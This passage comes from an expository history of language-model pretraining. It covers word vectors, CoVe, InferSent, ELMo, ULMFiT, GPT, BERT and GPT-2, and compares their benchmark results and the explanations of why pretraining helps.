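The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the neighbours that occur. Words with similar neighbours therefore get similar vectors, which is Harris's 1954 idea in a form that a computer can apply to very large collections of text. In practice, word2vec avoids the sum over the whole vocabulary, often by training the model to tell real neighbours from random words, much as Collobert and Weston had done.

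Such vectors were useful. *Learned in Translation* (McCann, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) compared networks that started with random word vectors to networks that started with GloVe, a set of vectors from Stanford computed from counts of words that occur together. GloVe raised accuracy on film-review sentences from 84.2% to 88.4%, and the F1 score on SQuAD from 65.4% to 76.0%.

The main limitation of these word vectors is that each word has only one. "Plot" can mean a story, a conspiracy or a piece of land, but its vector combines all three meanings and stays the same in every sentence. A network that uses the vector has to learn from its own labelled examples how the surrounding words determine which meaning applies. *Multilingual Text Representation* (2023) credits ELMo, a model from 2018, with making the vectors depend on context.

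### Pretraining a whole network

Word vectors also supplied only the lowest layer of a network, so the layers that combine words into sentences still started from random values. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, pretrained these layers as well. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network like Elman's with additional components that control what it keeps in memory.

They tried two self-supervised objectives, next-word prediction and a sequence autoencoder. The autoencoder reads a whole text, compresses it into one list of numbers and is trained to reproduce the text from that list, word by word. After pretraining with either objective, they fine-tuned the entire network on labelled examples.

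The best-known result comes from 10,662 short labelled texts from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. The table shows accuracy for the same kind of network initialised in several ways.

| Starting point | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random values | 79.7% |
| word2vec vectors from Google News | 79.5% |
| word2vec vectors from Amazon reviews | 76.7% |
| Next-word prediction, no extra text | 78.3% |
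| Autoencoder, no extra text | 79.7% |
| Autoencoder, with unlabelled IMDB film reviews | 81.4% |
| Autoencoder, with unlabelled Amazon film reviews | 83.3% |

Pretraining with the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon reviews raised accuracy from 79.7% to 83.3%. Word vectors trained on Amazon reviews did not help, so the benefit seems to have come from pretraining the layers that process whole sentences. Next-word prediction was slightly worse here than starting from random weights, though Dai and Le did not report trying it with the additional reviews. It was more successful on longer texts. On a collection of newsgroup messages, it reduced the error rate from 18.0% to 15.3%, compared with 15.6% for the autoencoder.

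The test set had about 1,066 reviews, so 3.6 percentage points is about 38 reviews. Labels also still gave better results when people could afford them. Another group had paid for labels on 215,154 phrases from the same reviews, and its model reached 85.4%. Dai and Le came within about two points of that using text that cost almost nothing.

Two years later, a variant of next-word prediction had a more striking success. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one letter or punctuation mark. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. The network's loss was 1.12 bits per byte, which is within the range Shannon had estimated per letter, although he used a simpler alphabet.

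The network had 4,096 internal values. Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it, recorded these values at the end of each review, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier relied heavily on one value, which became known as the sentiment neuron. A suitable cut-off on that value alone classified 92.3% of IMDB film reviews correctly, and all 4,096 values together gave 92.9%. A good model trained on labels alone scored 91.9%, and the best result from combining labelled and unlabelled text was 94.1%.

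The network was not explicitly trained to represent opinion, but a reviewer's attitude helps to predict the next words, as with "superb" in the example review. Fixing the value at one extreme while the network generated new reviews made them favourable, and fixing it at the other made them mostly unfavourable. This was further evidence that the network used the value for prediction.

On another set of film reviews, the classifier needed only a dozen labels to match some older models that had used thousands, and a few hundred to beat every earlier result. But the network was much less useful outside product and film reviews. On a test of whether two sentences describing images or videos have related meanings, its representations did worse than those of older models. Even on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, with 598,000 labelled examples available, it scored 95.2%, while a simple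 classifier using short word sequences scored 95.6%.

### The case for transfer from labels

In 2017 many researchers expected reusable language models to come from labelled data, as reusable vision models had. Computer vision researchers routinely trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and then reused most of the network for other tasks. Language had no equally obvious labelled task to start from, so researchers had to decide which one to use.

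McCann and colleagues, at the software company Salesforce, chose translation as the training task. A translation system has to encode each English word in its context to choose the right German word for one with several meanings, such as "plot". They trained an LSTM on up to seven million pairs of English and German sentences, then discarded the part that generated the German. The remaining part, the encoder, produced 600 numbers for each English word, called a context vector, or CoVe. The researchers joined each word's context vector to its GloVe vector and trained new networks on the combination.

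CoVe improved results on all seven tasks. Accuracy on film-review sentences rose from 88.4% to 91.1%, and the F1 score on SQuAD rose from 76.0% to 79.5%, but accuracy on SNLI rose by only 0.2 points. More translation data usually helped. The gain on SQuAD was 0.5 points with 30,000 sentence pairs, 1.1 with 210,000, and 3.5 with seven million.

InferSent used SNLI itself as the starting task. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, trained an encoder that turns a sentence into 4,096 numbers. The encoder processed the premise and the hypothesis separately, and a classifier chose among the three labels using only the two resulting lists of numbers, their products and their differences. The encoder therefore had to capture whatever mattered about each sentence in its list.

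Conneau and colleagues compared InferSent with Skip-Thought, a self-supervised model from 2015 that encodes a sentence and predicts the sentences before and after it. Skip-Thought learned from 64 million sentences, and its best version trained for a month, while InferSent learned from 570,000 sentence pairs in less than a day. The table shows how InferSent, Skip-Thought and OpenAI's network did when a simple classifier used their finished representations. The InferSent results are for a version also trained on MultiNLI.

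| Test | Skip-Thought | InferSent | OpenAI's review network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, favourable or not | 79.4% | 81.1% | 86.9% |
| Product reviews, favourable or not | 83.1% | 86.3% | 91.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 93.7% | 92.4% | 94.6% |
| Opinion in short phrases | 89.3% | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Relatedness of sentence pairs (correlation with human ratings) | 0.858 | 0.884 | 0.792 |

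OpenAI's network did much better on reviews, the kind of text it had trained on, and its training data probably included some of the same product reviews used in the tests. InferSent did better on phrases and relatedness. Training on labelled text therefore looked at least as good for someone who wanted one encoder for many purposes, and it took much less computation. *e-SNLI* (2018) took InferSent's results as encouragement for the view that labels can be more useful than a larger unlabelled collection.

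The comparison overstates how much labels helped, though, because both InferSent and CoVe's encoder received GloVe vectors as input, which were learned from a huge collection of unlabelled web text. Conneau and colleagues also tested InferSent's encoder with GloVe vectors but with its own connections left at random values. It scored 77.5% on film reviews, and training on SNLI raised this only to 79.9%. The untrained encoder also matched Skip-Thought on relatedness.

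The choice of labelled task could also limit what a system learned. In Conneau and colleagues' comparison, sentence representations from an English–French translation system scored only 64.7% on film reviews, far below the score for simple averages of word vectors. McCann and colleagues had more success with translation, perhaps because they kept a separate vector for every word. SNLI contained artefacts, and Gururangan and colleagues cite work by Dasgupta and others showing that InferSent relied on clues from individual words. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) likewise argues that what InferSent's representations capture depends largely on its training examples.

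Conneau and colleagues warned that networks easily specialise in the quirks of a labelled task and lose other information about the sentence. They suggested that training on a large unlabelled collection makes it harder for a network to specialise in this way. One of their encoders did better than another on SNLI but worse on the other tasks.

Both labelled approaches improved with more data, but someone had to translate or write every additional pair. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) names the expense of this work as the main limit on CoVe. Even in 2017, the labelled approach did not lead on every task. In McCann and colleagues' own comparison on IMDB film reviews, their best model scored 91.8%, behind Dai and Le's autoencoder at 92.8% and OpenAI's network at 92.9%.

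## Pretraining overtakes training on labels alone, 2018 to 2019

At the end of 2017, transfer from labelled tasks still seemed a reasonable approach for language. A year later, models pretrained on unlabelled text had the best published scores on most standard English tests. ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT and BERT all appeared in 2018, and GPT-2 followed in February 2019. Newer models score near the maximum on the benchmarks of those years, but the original scores are still useful for comparing the methods.

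### ELMo and ULMFiT

Unlike word2vec and GloVe, ELMo computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep contextualized word representations*. It has two LSTMs trained on about 30 million sentences, one to predict the next word and the other to predict the previous word. When the forward network reaches "plot" in "The plot drags but the acting is superb", it has read only "The", but the backward network has already read "acting", which makes it more likely that "plot" means a story than a conspiracy.

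For each word, the two networks together produce three lists of numbers: h₀ from the word's spelling, and h₁ and h₂ from their first and second layers. A model for a particular task receives a mixture of the three:

ELMo vector = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

The weights s add up to 1, and γ scales the result. The task model learns these four numbers from its labelled examples, while the LSTMs stay fixed. Different tasks can use different mixtures, which helps because the lower layer encodes more about grammar and the upper layer more about a word's meaning in context.

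Adding ELMo vectors to existing models improved results on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tested. The F1 score on SQuAD rose from 81.1% to 85.8%, which removed a quarter of the error, while accuracy on SNLI rose only from 88.0% to 88.7%. One task allowed a direct comparison with CoVe, whose vectors were pretrained on translation, a labelled task. McCann and colleagues' network for sorting film-review sentences into five grades scored 53.7% with CoVe and 54.7% with ELMo. The difference is small, since repeated runs with ELMo varied by about half a point.

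With ELMo, the network that performed the task still started from random values. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, instead fine-tuned a whole pretrained network, as Dai and Le had done in 2015. Howard and Ruder thought this approach had not caught on because researchers did not know how to fine-tune language models well. Training on a few labelled examples can quickly overwrite what the network learned in pretraining, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

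Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, trains an LSTM in three stages. The LSTM first learns to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia. It then does the same on text from the task, such as film reviews, without using the labels. In the last stage it learns to predict the labels. To limit forgetting in this stage, Howard and Ruder adjusted only the top layer at first, then began adjusting the lower layers one at a time. They also made each layer learn 2.6 times more slowly than the one above it.

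With 100 labelled IMDB reviews, ULMFiT did as well as the same kind of network trained from scratch on 1,000. When Howard and Ruder also let the second stage use 50,000 unlabelled reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled reviews matched training from scratch on 10,000. The paper's abstract gives this hundredfold figure without mentioning the unlabelled reviews. With all 25,000 labelled reviews, ULMFiT's error rate was 4.6%, compared with 5.9% for the best earlier system and 8.2% for CoVe. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse results from rerunning the published code.

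Howard and Ruder's other experiments indicate that text similar to the task's own was more useful than general text. On a validation set of IMDB reviews, a classifier trained from scratch had an error rate of 9.9%. Pretraining on Wikipedia alone reduced this to 7.0%, word prediction on the reviews alone apparently reduced it to 5.6%, and the two together reduced it to 5.0%. The Wikipedia stage mattered most where labels were scarce. It nearly halved the error rate, from 10.7% to 5.7%, on a question-sorting task with 5,500 labelled examples, but made almost no difference on a news-topic task with 120,000.

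### The transformer and GPT

LSTMs limited how much text researchers could use. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which computes its internal values for the tenth word from those for the ninth, so it has to work through a passage one word at a time. A machine with many processors can train on several passages at once, but it can't split the steps within a passage among its processors. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, points out that this limit becomes critical for long passages, because fewer of them fit into memory together.

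A transformer avoids this with a calculation called attention. In each layer, it compares a token's representation with those of other tokens in the passage, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weighted average to compute the token's new representation. Additional numbers encode each token's position, since an average alone ignores word order. The calculation for one token doesn't depend on the result for another in the same layer, so a computer can process the whole passage at once. This also works when training on next-token prediction, because the whole text is already available and the program only has to block each position from using later ones.

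The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). A passage of 128 tokens needs 16,384 comparisons, and one of 512 tokens needs 262,144, sixteen times as many. Devlin and colleagues therefore used 128-token passages for 90% of BERT's training steps. The larger BERT went through its training text about 40 times in four days, on 64 of Google's specialised chips. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) says the transformer became the standard design because of this parallel processing.

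OpenAI's first GPT combined a transformer with fine-tuning of the whole network. Radford and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They chose books for their long stretches of continuous text. ELMo's training text was about as large, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn how one sentence leads to the next.

Radford and colleagues adapted their model to each kind of task by changing the input, whereas earlier systems often needed a different network. For inference, they joined the premise and the hypothesis into one sequence with a marker between them. For multiple-choice questions, they ran the model once for each answer, with the passage and question in front, and compared the results. The only new parameters were those for the markers and a small output layer.

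GPT set new records on 9 of 12 datasets. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system, and correctly answered 59.0% of questions from English exams in Chinese schools, compared with 53.3%. On RTE, an inference dataset with only 2,490 training examples, it scored 56.0%, below an earlier model's 61.7%. It averaged 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks, compared with a previous best of 68.9.

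### BERT

BERT raised the GLUE score to 80.5 a few months later, 7.7 points above GPT. Like GPT, it is a transformer, but it trains mainly by predicting masked words, so every layer can use the words on both sides of a given word. ELMo also uses both sides, but its two networks each read in one direction and are joined only at the end.

BERT had a second self-supervised objective, which was to predict whether one stretch of text followed another. In half of the training pairs, the second stretch did follow the first, and in the other half it came from elsewhere in the collection. Devlin and colleagues hoped that this objective would help with tasks about pairs of texts. Leaving it out lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 83.9% on MultiNLI, and from 88.4% to 84.9% on a task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

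On SQuAD, a combination of several BERT models reached an F1 score of 93.2%, above the leaderboard's human score of 91.2%. Devlin and colleagues had first fine-tuned these models on another set of questions, but skipping this step lowered the F1 score by at most 0.4 points. SQuAD is a narrow test, so the result did not mean that BERT could read as well as a person in general.

Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT to allow a fairer comparison. On GLUE, excluding one faulty task, GPT averaged 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1. More than half of the larger BERT's improvement over GPT therefore came without an increase in model size. But the smaller BERT was also trained on about four times as much text as GPT, with four times as many words per training step, so the two differed in more than their training objective.

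### Next-token and masked-word prediction compared

In a passage of 512 tokens, next-token prediction gives 511 training signals, while masked-word prediction at BERT's rate of 15% gives about 77. BERT can't predict all the tokens at once because it uses context from both sides, and over several layers, information about a word would reach the position where the model is supposed to predict it.

Each masked prediction has more context, however. In the same passage, a next-token prediction can use 256 earlier tokens on average, and the first few predictions have almost none. A masked prediction can use the roughly 435 tokens that the program did not select, whether they come before or after it. Context also affects the representations. A left-to-right model's representation of "plot" in the film review can reflect no other word but "The", even after the model has read the whole sentence, although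 its representations of later words can draw on earlier ones.

Devlin and colleagues tested whether the additional context made up for the loss of signals. They compared a masked model with a left-to-right model of the same size, training both on the same text and without the task of matching pairs. The masked model learned slightly more slowly but overtook the left-to-right model on MultiNLI almost immediately. It did better on all five tasks they report, by 0.5 points on film reviews and by ten on SQuAD (87.9% against 77.8%).

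SQuAD is an especially hard test for a left-to-right model, because it must mark where an answer begins without using the words that follow. When Devlin and colleagues added a new LSTM that read in both directions on top of the left-to-right model, its score rose to 84.9%, so most of the ten-point gap came from the context the model lacked when it answered. Masked-word prediction was still the better choice at this scale for labelling or comparing existing texts.

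### GPT-2 and the case for next-token prediction

Next-token prediction has a different advantage, which comes from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A next-token model supplies every factor on the right, so it can generate text by choosing one token, adding it to the input and predicting the next. BERT can fill in a blank, but it has no equally direct way to write an answer of unknown length.

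Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, that a language model could learn tasks without labelled datasets. A translation task can be written as one sequence containing an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence and its French translation. The usual supervised loss counts only errors in the French part, while the next-token loss counts errors across the whole sequence, so a model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. In small experiments, models learned tasks this way, but much more slowly than with ordinary supervision.

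One page in GPT-2's training text, for example, mentions that "perfume" sounds better in French and then gives the word "parfum", which is in effect a small translation exercise. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to recognise and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. To collect varied text, they took pages that Reddit users had linked to and that had received at least three points from other users. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, they had about 8 million documents. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT.

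Earlier tests of GPT had suggested that this might work. In one test, Radford and colleagues added "very" to the end of a film review and checked whether GPT gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Its scores on several such tests rose steadily during pretraining, before any fine-tuning.

OpenAI tested GPT-2 on many tasks without giving it training examples for them, an approach called zero-shot. Given a passage and a conversation about it, GPT-2 answered questions from the CoQA dataset with an F1 score of 55%, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. It also beat the previous records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets. On LAMBADA, where people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess a passage's last word, GPT-2 was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for the best earlier system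 and over 95% for people.

BERT scored 89% on CoQA after fine-tuning, according to Paper Highlights' *language models are unsupervised multitask learners* (2019), a set of notes on the GPT-2 paper. GPT-2 did poorly on other tests. It answered only 4.1% of factual questions correctly in one, and its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100, it scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. The best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5 from French into English. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that such scores were far from the best.

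In 2019, anyone who needed high accuracy on one task and had labels for it would have done better with BERT. The argument for next-token prediction was that the same model could attempt any task that people could write down as text, without a new output layer or new labels. OpenAI pursued this with GPT-3 in 2020, and general-purpose systems have mostly used next-token prediction since. Next-token prediction also gets more training signals from each passage, which may have helped, though Devlin and colleagues' comparison gives no sign that this outweighed BERT's extra context.

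### Unlabelled text and labelled tasks under equal conditions

ELMo, GPT and BERT all did better than earlier systems, but differed from them in several ways at once. In *Can You Tell Me How to Get Past Sesame Street?*, Wang, Hula and colleagues (2018) compared training tasks more systematically. They trained the same two-layer LSTM on each of many tasks, some labelled and some unlabelled. They then froze it and trained a separate small model on top for each of the nine GLUE tasks. The table shows some of the average scores.

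| What the LSTM learned first | Examples | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random connections) | none | 68.2 |
| Translation from English to German | 3.4 million | 68.1 |
| Generating the next sentence, as in Skip-Thought | 4 million | 68.7 |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 393,000 | 69.1 |
| Word prediction on Wikipedia | 4 million | 70.1 |
| Word prediction on the Billion Word Benchmark | 30 million | 70.4 |

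Models pretrained on word prediction scored highest, ahead of those trained only on the labels of each GLUE task, which averaged 69.1. MultiNLI was the best labelled task for pretraining. The amount of text does not fully explain word prediction's lead, because translation and next-sentence generation had about as many examples as word prediction on Wikipedia and still did worse.

The differences are small, though. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with random connections five times, the average varied with a standard deviation of 0.4. Most of word prediction's advantage came from one task, CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Word prediction on the larger collection scored 30.7 on CoLA, and MultiNLI scored 16.7. On the other eight tasks, MultiNLI averaged 75.6 and word prediction 75.3. The clearest conclusion is that word prediction teaches a network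 more about grammar than the labelled tasks do.

Wang and colleagues were worried that an untrained LSTM did so well. It did well partly because every version, including the untrained one, received word vectors from ELMo, and a direct connection passed these to the small model on top. The untrained network therefore already benefited from language modelling, which probably made the differences between the training tasks look smaller. The researchers also lacked the computing time to tune each version. They found that different GLUE tasks benefited from different kinds of pretraining.

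Labels were still useful in combination with unlabelled text. An LSTM trained on all the tasks together scored 70.4 on the development examples, the same as one trained on word prediction alone. On the hidden test set it scored 68.5, and the word-prediction model scored 66.5. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the smaller BERT on one more task before fine-tuning it on GLUE. Training on MultiNLI raised its GLUE average from 78.8 to 79.6, and its score on the small inference dataset RTE from 69.7% to 76.9%. Training on translation lowered the average to 73.9, and they suspected catastrophic forgetting was the cause.

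### Objective, architecture and size

The papers on GPT, BERT and GPT-2 include experiments that change fewer things at a time.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Test | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining added | GPT's transformer | average of eight GLUE tasks | 59.9 → 74.7 |
| LSTM replaced by transformer | GPT's text and objective | average of eight GLUE tasks | 69.1 → 74.7 |
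| Next-token replaced by masked-word prediction | BERT's text and smaller size | MultiNLI | 82.1% → 83.9% |
| 110 million parameters increased to 340 million | BERT's text and objectives | MultiNLI | 84.4% → 86.6% |
| 117 million parameters increased to 1.5 billion | GPT-2's text and objective | LAMBADA | 46.0% → 63.2% |

Pretraining made the largest difference to GPT's results, raising its average score by 14.8 points, from 59.9 to 74.7. An LSTM with pretraining averaged 69.1, well above the transformer without it, so the transformer's success did not come from its design alone. The gain depended heavily on the task. CoLA and a test of sentence similarity, each with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples, account for about two thirds of the average gain. On MultiNLI, with 393,000 labels, pretraining still added 6.1 points.

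The comparison between the LSTM and the transformer is harder to interpret because the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so some of the 5.6-point difference may come from depth. The comparison also leaves out the transformer's main practical advantage, that researchers can train it on more text in the same time.

Larger models helped even when labels were scarce. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT models with 3 to 24 layers on the same text, then fine-tuned them on a paraphrase task with only 3,600 labelled examples. Accuracy rose from 79.8% with the smallest model to 87.8% with the largest. A large network trained from scratch on so few examples would normally memorise them. The team believed they were the first to show convincingly that pretraining could make very large models useful for tasks with very little labelled data.

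The effect of the amount of text is the hardest to isolate. BERT's left-to-right version was trained on four times as much text as GPT, but both scored about 82% on MultiNLI (on different sets of examples). This suggests that more text alone did little for that task at that model size. Paper Highlights points out that nobody had trained the earlier models on GPT-2's web pages, so GPT-2's records could be due to either the model or the text. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of text for their LSTMs and found that more data improved results only slightly for most training tasks. Word prediction and translation were the most promising.

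## Why pretrained models generalised better

Radford, Devlin and their colleagues showed that pretraining improved results on most tasks, but they did not set out to explain why. Later explanations concern the amount of information in the training signal, the skills that prediction requires, the features a model relies on, and the starting point for fine-tuning. To compare them, it helps to distinguish between two kinds of generalisation, to new examples from the same source as the training data and to examples collected differently. Some results that seem to contradict each other concern different kinds of generalisation.

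### Signal per example

LeCun's explanation starts from how much information the right answers contain. In 2016, as Synced quotes him, he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning the icing, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) the cherry. A later slide by LeCun (2022) estimates the information per training example at a few bits for some examples in reinforcement learning, 10 to 10,000 bits in supervised learning, and millions of bits in self-supervised learning, which it illustrates with video prediction. He explains the 10-bit figure in an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. A photograph in ImageNet belongs to one of 1,000 categories, so its label carries slightly less than 10 bits.

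These figures are upper bounds, because an answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits on average. A label that is either "positive" or "negative" carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The film review in the first section has one label but eight tokens to predict, so its label provides at most 1 bit and its tokens at most about 125 bits.

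The bound is a poor guide to how much a model learns. A token carries 15.6 bits only for a model that assigns all 50,000 tokens equal probability. After training, the first GPT had an average surprisal of about 4.2 bits per token, and some of that was unavoidable, since no model can reliably predict whether an author will write "film" or "movie". Each digit in a page of random digits has a surprisal of 3.3 bits however long the model trains, but the digits contain nothing to learn. Video also contains much unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of leaves. Even a bit that a model can learn may be irrelevant to the task, whereas the single bit in a sentiment label is exactly what a sentiment classifier needs.

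The number of bits doesn't distinguish labelled from unlabelled data either. A German translation is a label, because a person wrote it as the answer, and a 20-token translation carries up to 312 bits. Yet Wang and colleagues found that pretraining on translation worked less well than pretraining on word prediction with a similar number of examples.

Researchers in reinforcement learning disputed LeCun's estimate for their own field. Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley showed a picture of a cake covered in cherries and described a method that treats whatever a failed attempt achieved as if it had been the goal, so that every attempt gives a signal. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since extended the argument to include the computation each example needs, multiplying the bits per example by the number of examples that a given amount of computation can process. Pretraining gives a signal at every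 token, while reinforcement learning may need tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning to get one reward.

Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tested whether the benefit of pretraining comes mainly from the huge amount of outside text. If it does, a model pretrained without that text should lose most of the benefit. They pretrained a network on the text of a labelled dataset without its labels, then fine-tuned it on the same text with the labels. Most of their experiments used ELECTRA, a network with 14 million parameters that learns to detect which words in a passage another small network has replaced. They compared the result with the published ELECTRA, pretrained on books and Wikipedia, and with a version pretrained on a random sample of Wikipedia the same size as each dataset. The table shows accuracy on five of the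 ten datasets.

| Task | Size of text | No pretraining | Pretrained on the task's own text | Pretrained on a Wikipedia sample of equal size | Pretrained on books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of news articles | 27 MB | 91.8% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Whether two forum questions mean the same (QQP) | 43 MB | 82.9% | 90.7% | 89.2% | 90.3% |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 65 MB | 65.5% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 82.3% |
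| Paraphrases with similar wording (PAWS) | 139 MB | 50.0% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Choosing a connecting word between sentences | 293 MB | 17.0% | 22.4% | 22.5% | 24.6% |

Pretraining on the task's own text did better than pretraining on about 16 GB of books and Wikipedia on seven of the ten datasets. With a larger network of BERT's type, which had 110 million parameters, it did better on five. Krishna and colleagues also split a dataset in half and found that pretraining on one half and fine-tuning on the other worked about as well as using one half for both, so the network did not need to see the same sentences twice.

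For classification, then, most of the improvement did not depend on knowledge from outside the dataset. This is evidence against the idea that pretraining works mainly because it uses more text, but it supports the other part of LeCun's argument. Both networks were trained on the same sentences and labels. The only difference was that the pretrained one had first been trained on a task whose answers came from the text itself.

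Outside text made more difference on tasks with more complex answers. ELECTRA's F1 score on SQuAD was 15.8% without pretraining, 63.0% after pretraining on the task's own text, and 76.0% after pretraining on books and Wikipedia. On finding names in text, the larger network got only 40% of the usual improvement from the task's own text. Krishna and colleagues also worked with small models, and they accept that GPT-3's ability to perform tasks without fine-tuning is clear evidence of knowledge from its pretraining text. A 27 MB collection of news articles does not contain most of the facts that people ask such a system about.

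### What predicting a word requires

Another explanation is that almost any linguistic skill, and much knowledge of the world, helps to predict some word somewhere.

| Text so far | Next word | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviews of the film | were | the verb agrees with "reviews", although "film" is closer |
| The Eiffel Tower stands in | Paris | a fact |
| Tickets cost 12 dollars each, so the three of us paid | 36 | multiplication |

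Meta AI's essay *Self-supervised Learning* gives the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". To fill both gaps well, a model has to represent that lions and cheetahs chase antelopes there, whereas cats chase mice in kitchens.

A model that has not learned agreement might give "was" and "were" a probability of 0.4 each in the first sentence, which makes the surprisal of "were" 1.3 bits. If a model gives "were" a probability of 0.8, the surprisal falls to 0.3 bits. Surprisal is the loss that gradient descent reduces, so training will tend to produce a model that tracks the subject of a sentence.

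Prediction does not necessarily force a model to learn every such skill, though. If one token in 100,000 depends on multiplication, and being able to multiply lowers the loss on that token by 5 bits, the skill lowers the average loss by only 0.00005 bits. A model can reduce its loss by more than that in many other ways, and it can memorise common multiplications. It should learn frequently used skills first, and may need a great deal of text or a very large number of parameters to learn rare ones.

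Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, proved a more precise version for text classification. They begin with an imaginary perfect predictor, which gives the true probability of every possible next word. To classify a film review, one could add "This movie is" to the end and compare the probabilities of adjectives such as "good" and "boring". This works better than comparing the probabilities of ":)" and ":(" straight after the review, where most of the probability would go to words like "The", which start a new sentence.

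Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it. For film reviews, "good" would have a positive weight and "boring" a negative one. Let τ be the classification loss of the best such sum when no weight is larger than B. Then a real language model's probabilities can solve the task with a loss of at most:

τ + √(2B²ε / γ)

Here ε is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy loss, calculated with natural logarithms, exceeds the lowest possible loss. γ, which is at most 1, measures how well the training text covers the task. If film reviews like those in the task make up a tenth of the training text, γ is about 0.1. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value halves the second term, so a better language model has a better guarantee on every natural task, including tasks its developers never considered.

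The formula gives a weak numerical guarantee. Suppose that adjectives like "good" and "boring" have a combined probability of 10% after a review. The weights then have to be at least 10 to bring a common measure of classification loss to zero. If B is 10, ε is 0.0001 and γ is 1, the second term is √(2 × 100 × 0.0001) = 0.14. But if reviews make up a thousandth of the training text, the term grows to 4.5, which is more than the loss of 1 for a classifier that ignores its input. This is the worst case, in which the language model makes all its errors on film reviews. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for models whose errors are more evenly spread.

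The assumption that ordinary tasks are natural holds up fairly well. Saunshi and colleagues used a small GPT-2's probabilities for about 30 relevant words to classify sentences from film reviews, with 82.6% accuracy. Adding a prompt raised accuracy to 85.4%, as expected from the theory, because a prompt makes the relevant words more likely and allows smaller weights. A classifier that used GPT-2's full representation of the sentence reached 87.5%, and fine-tuning the whole model gave 91.4%.

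The theorem covers any model with a low enough loss, even one that only counts word sequences, so it does not explain why neural networks reach a low loss on sentences they have never seen. It also does not cover fine-tuning, BERT, or tasks other than classification. Saunshi and colleagues found that GPT-2's ordinary representations worked better than the ones their main theorem describes, and they could only partly explain why.

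### Unfamiliar text and shortcuts

Both explanations so far would allow a model to do well only on text like its training examples. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested whether pretraining also helps when the text changes. They fine-tuned models on one kind of text, such as short reviews by film critics, and tested them on another, such as long reviews by ordinary viewers. BERT lost very little on some of these tests. After learning inference from telephone conversations, it scored 81.4% on more telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. When models had to judge how similar two sentences are, an LSTM's score fell by more than 35% on unfamiliar text. The score of RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook pretrained on about ten times as much text, rose slightly.

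Pretrained models were also better at recognising text that did not belong to the task. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on film reviews and then gave them other material, including online discussions of motorcycles and space. A classifier should be less confident about such text than about film reviews, but many of the older models were more confident about it.

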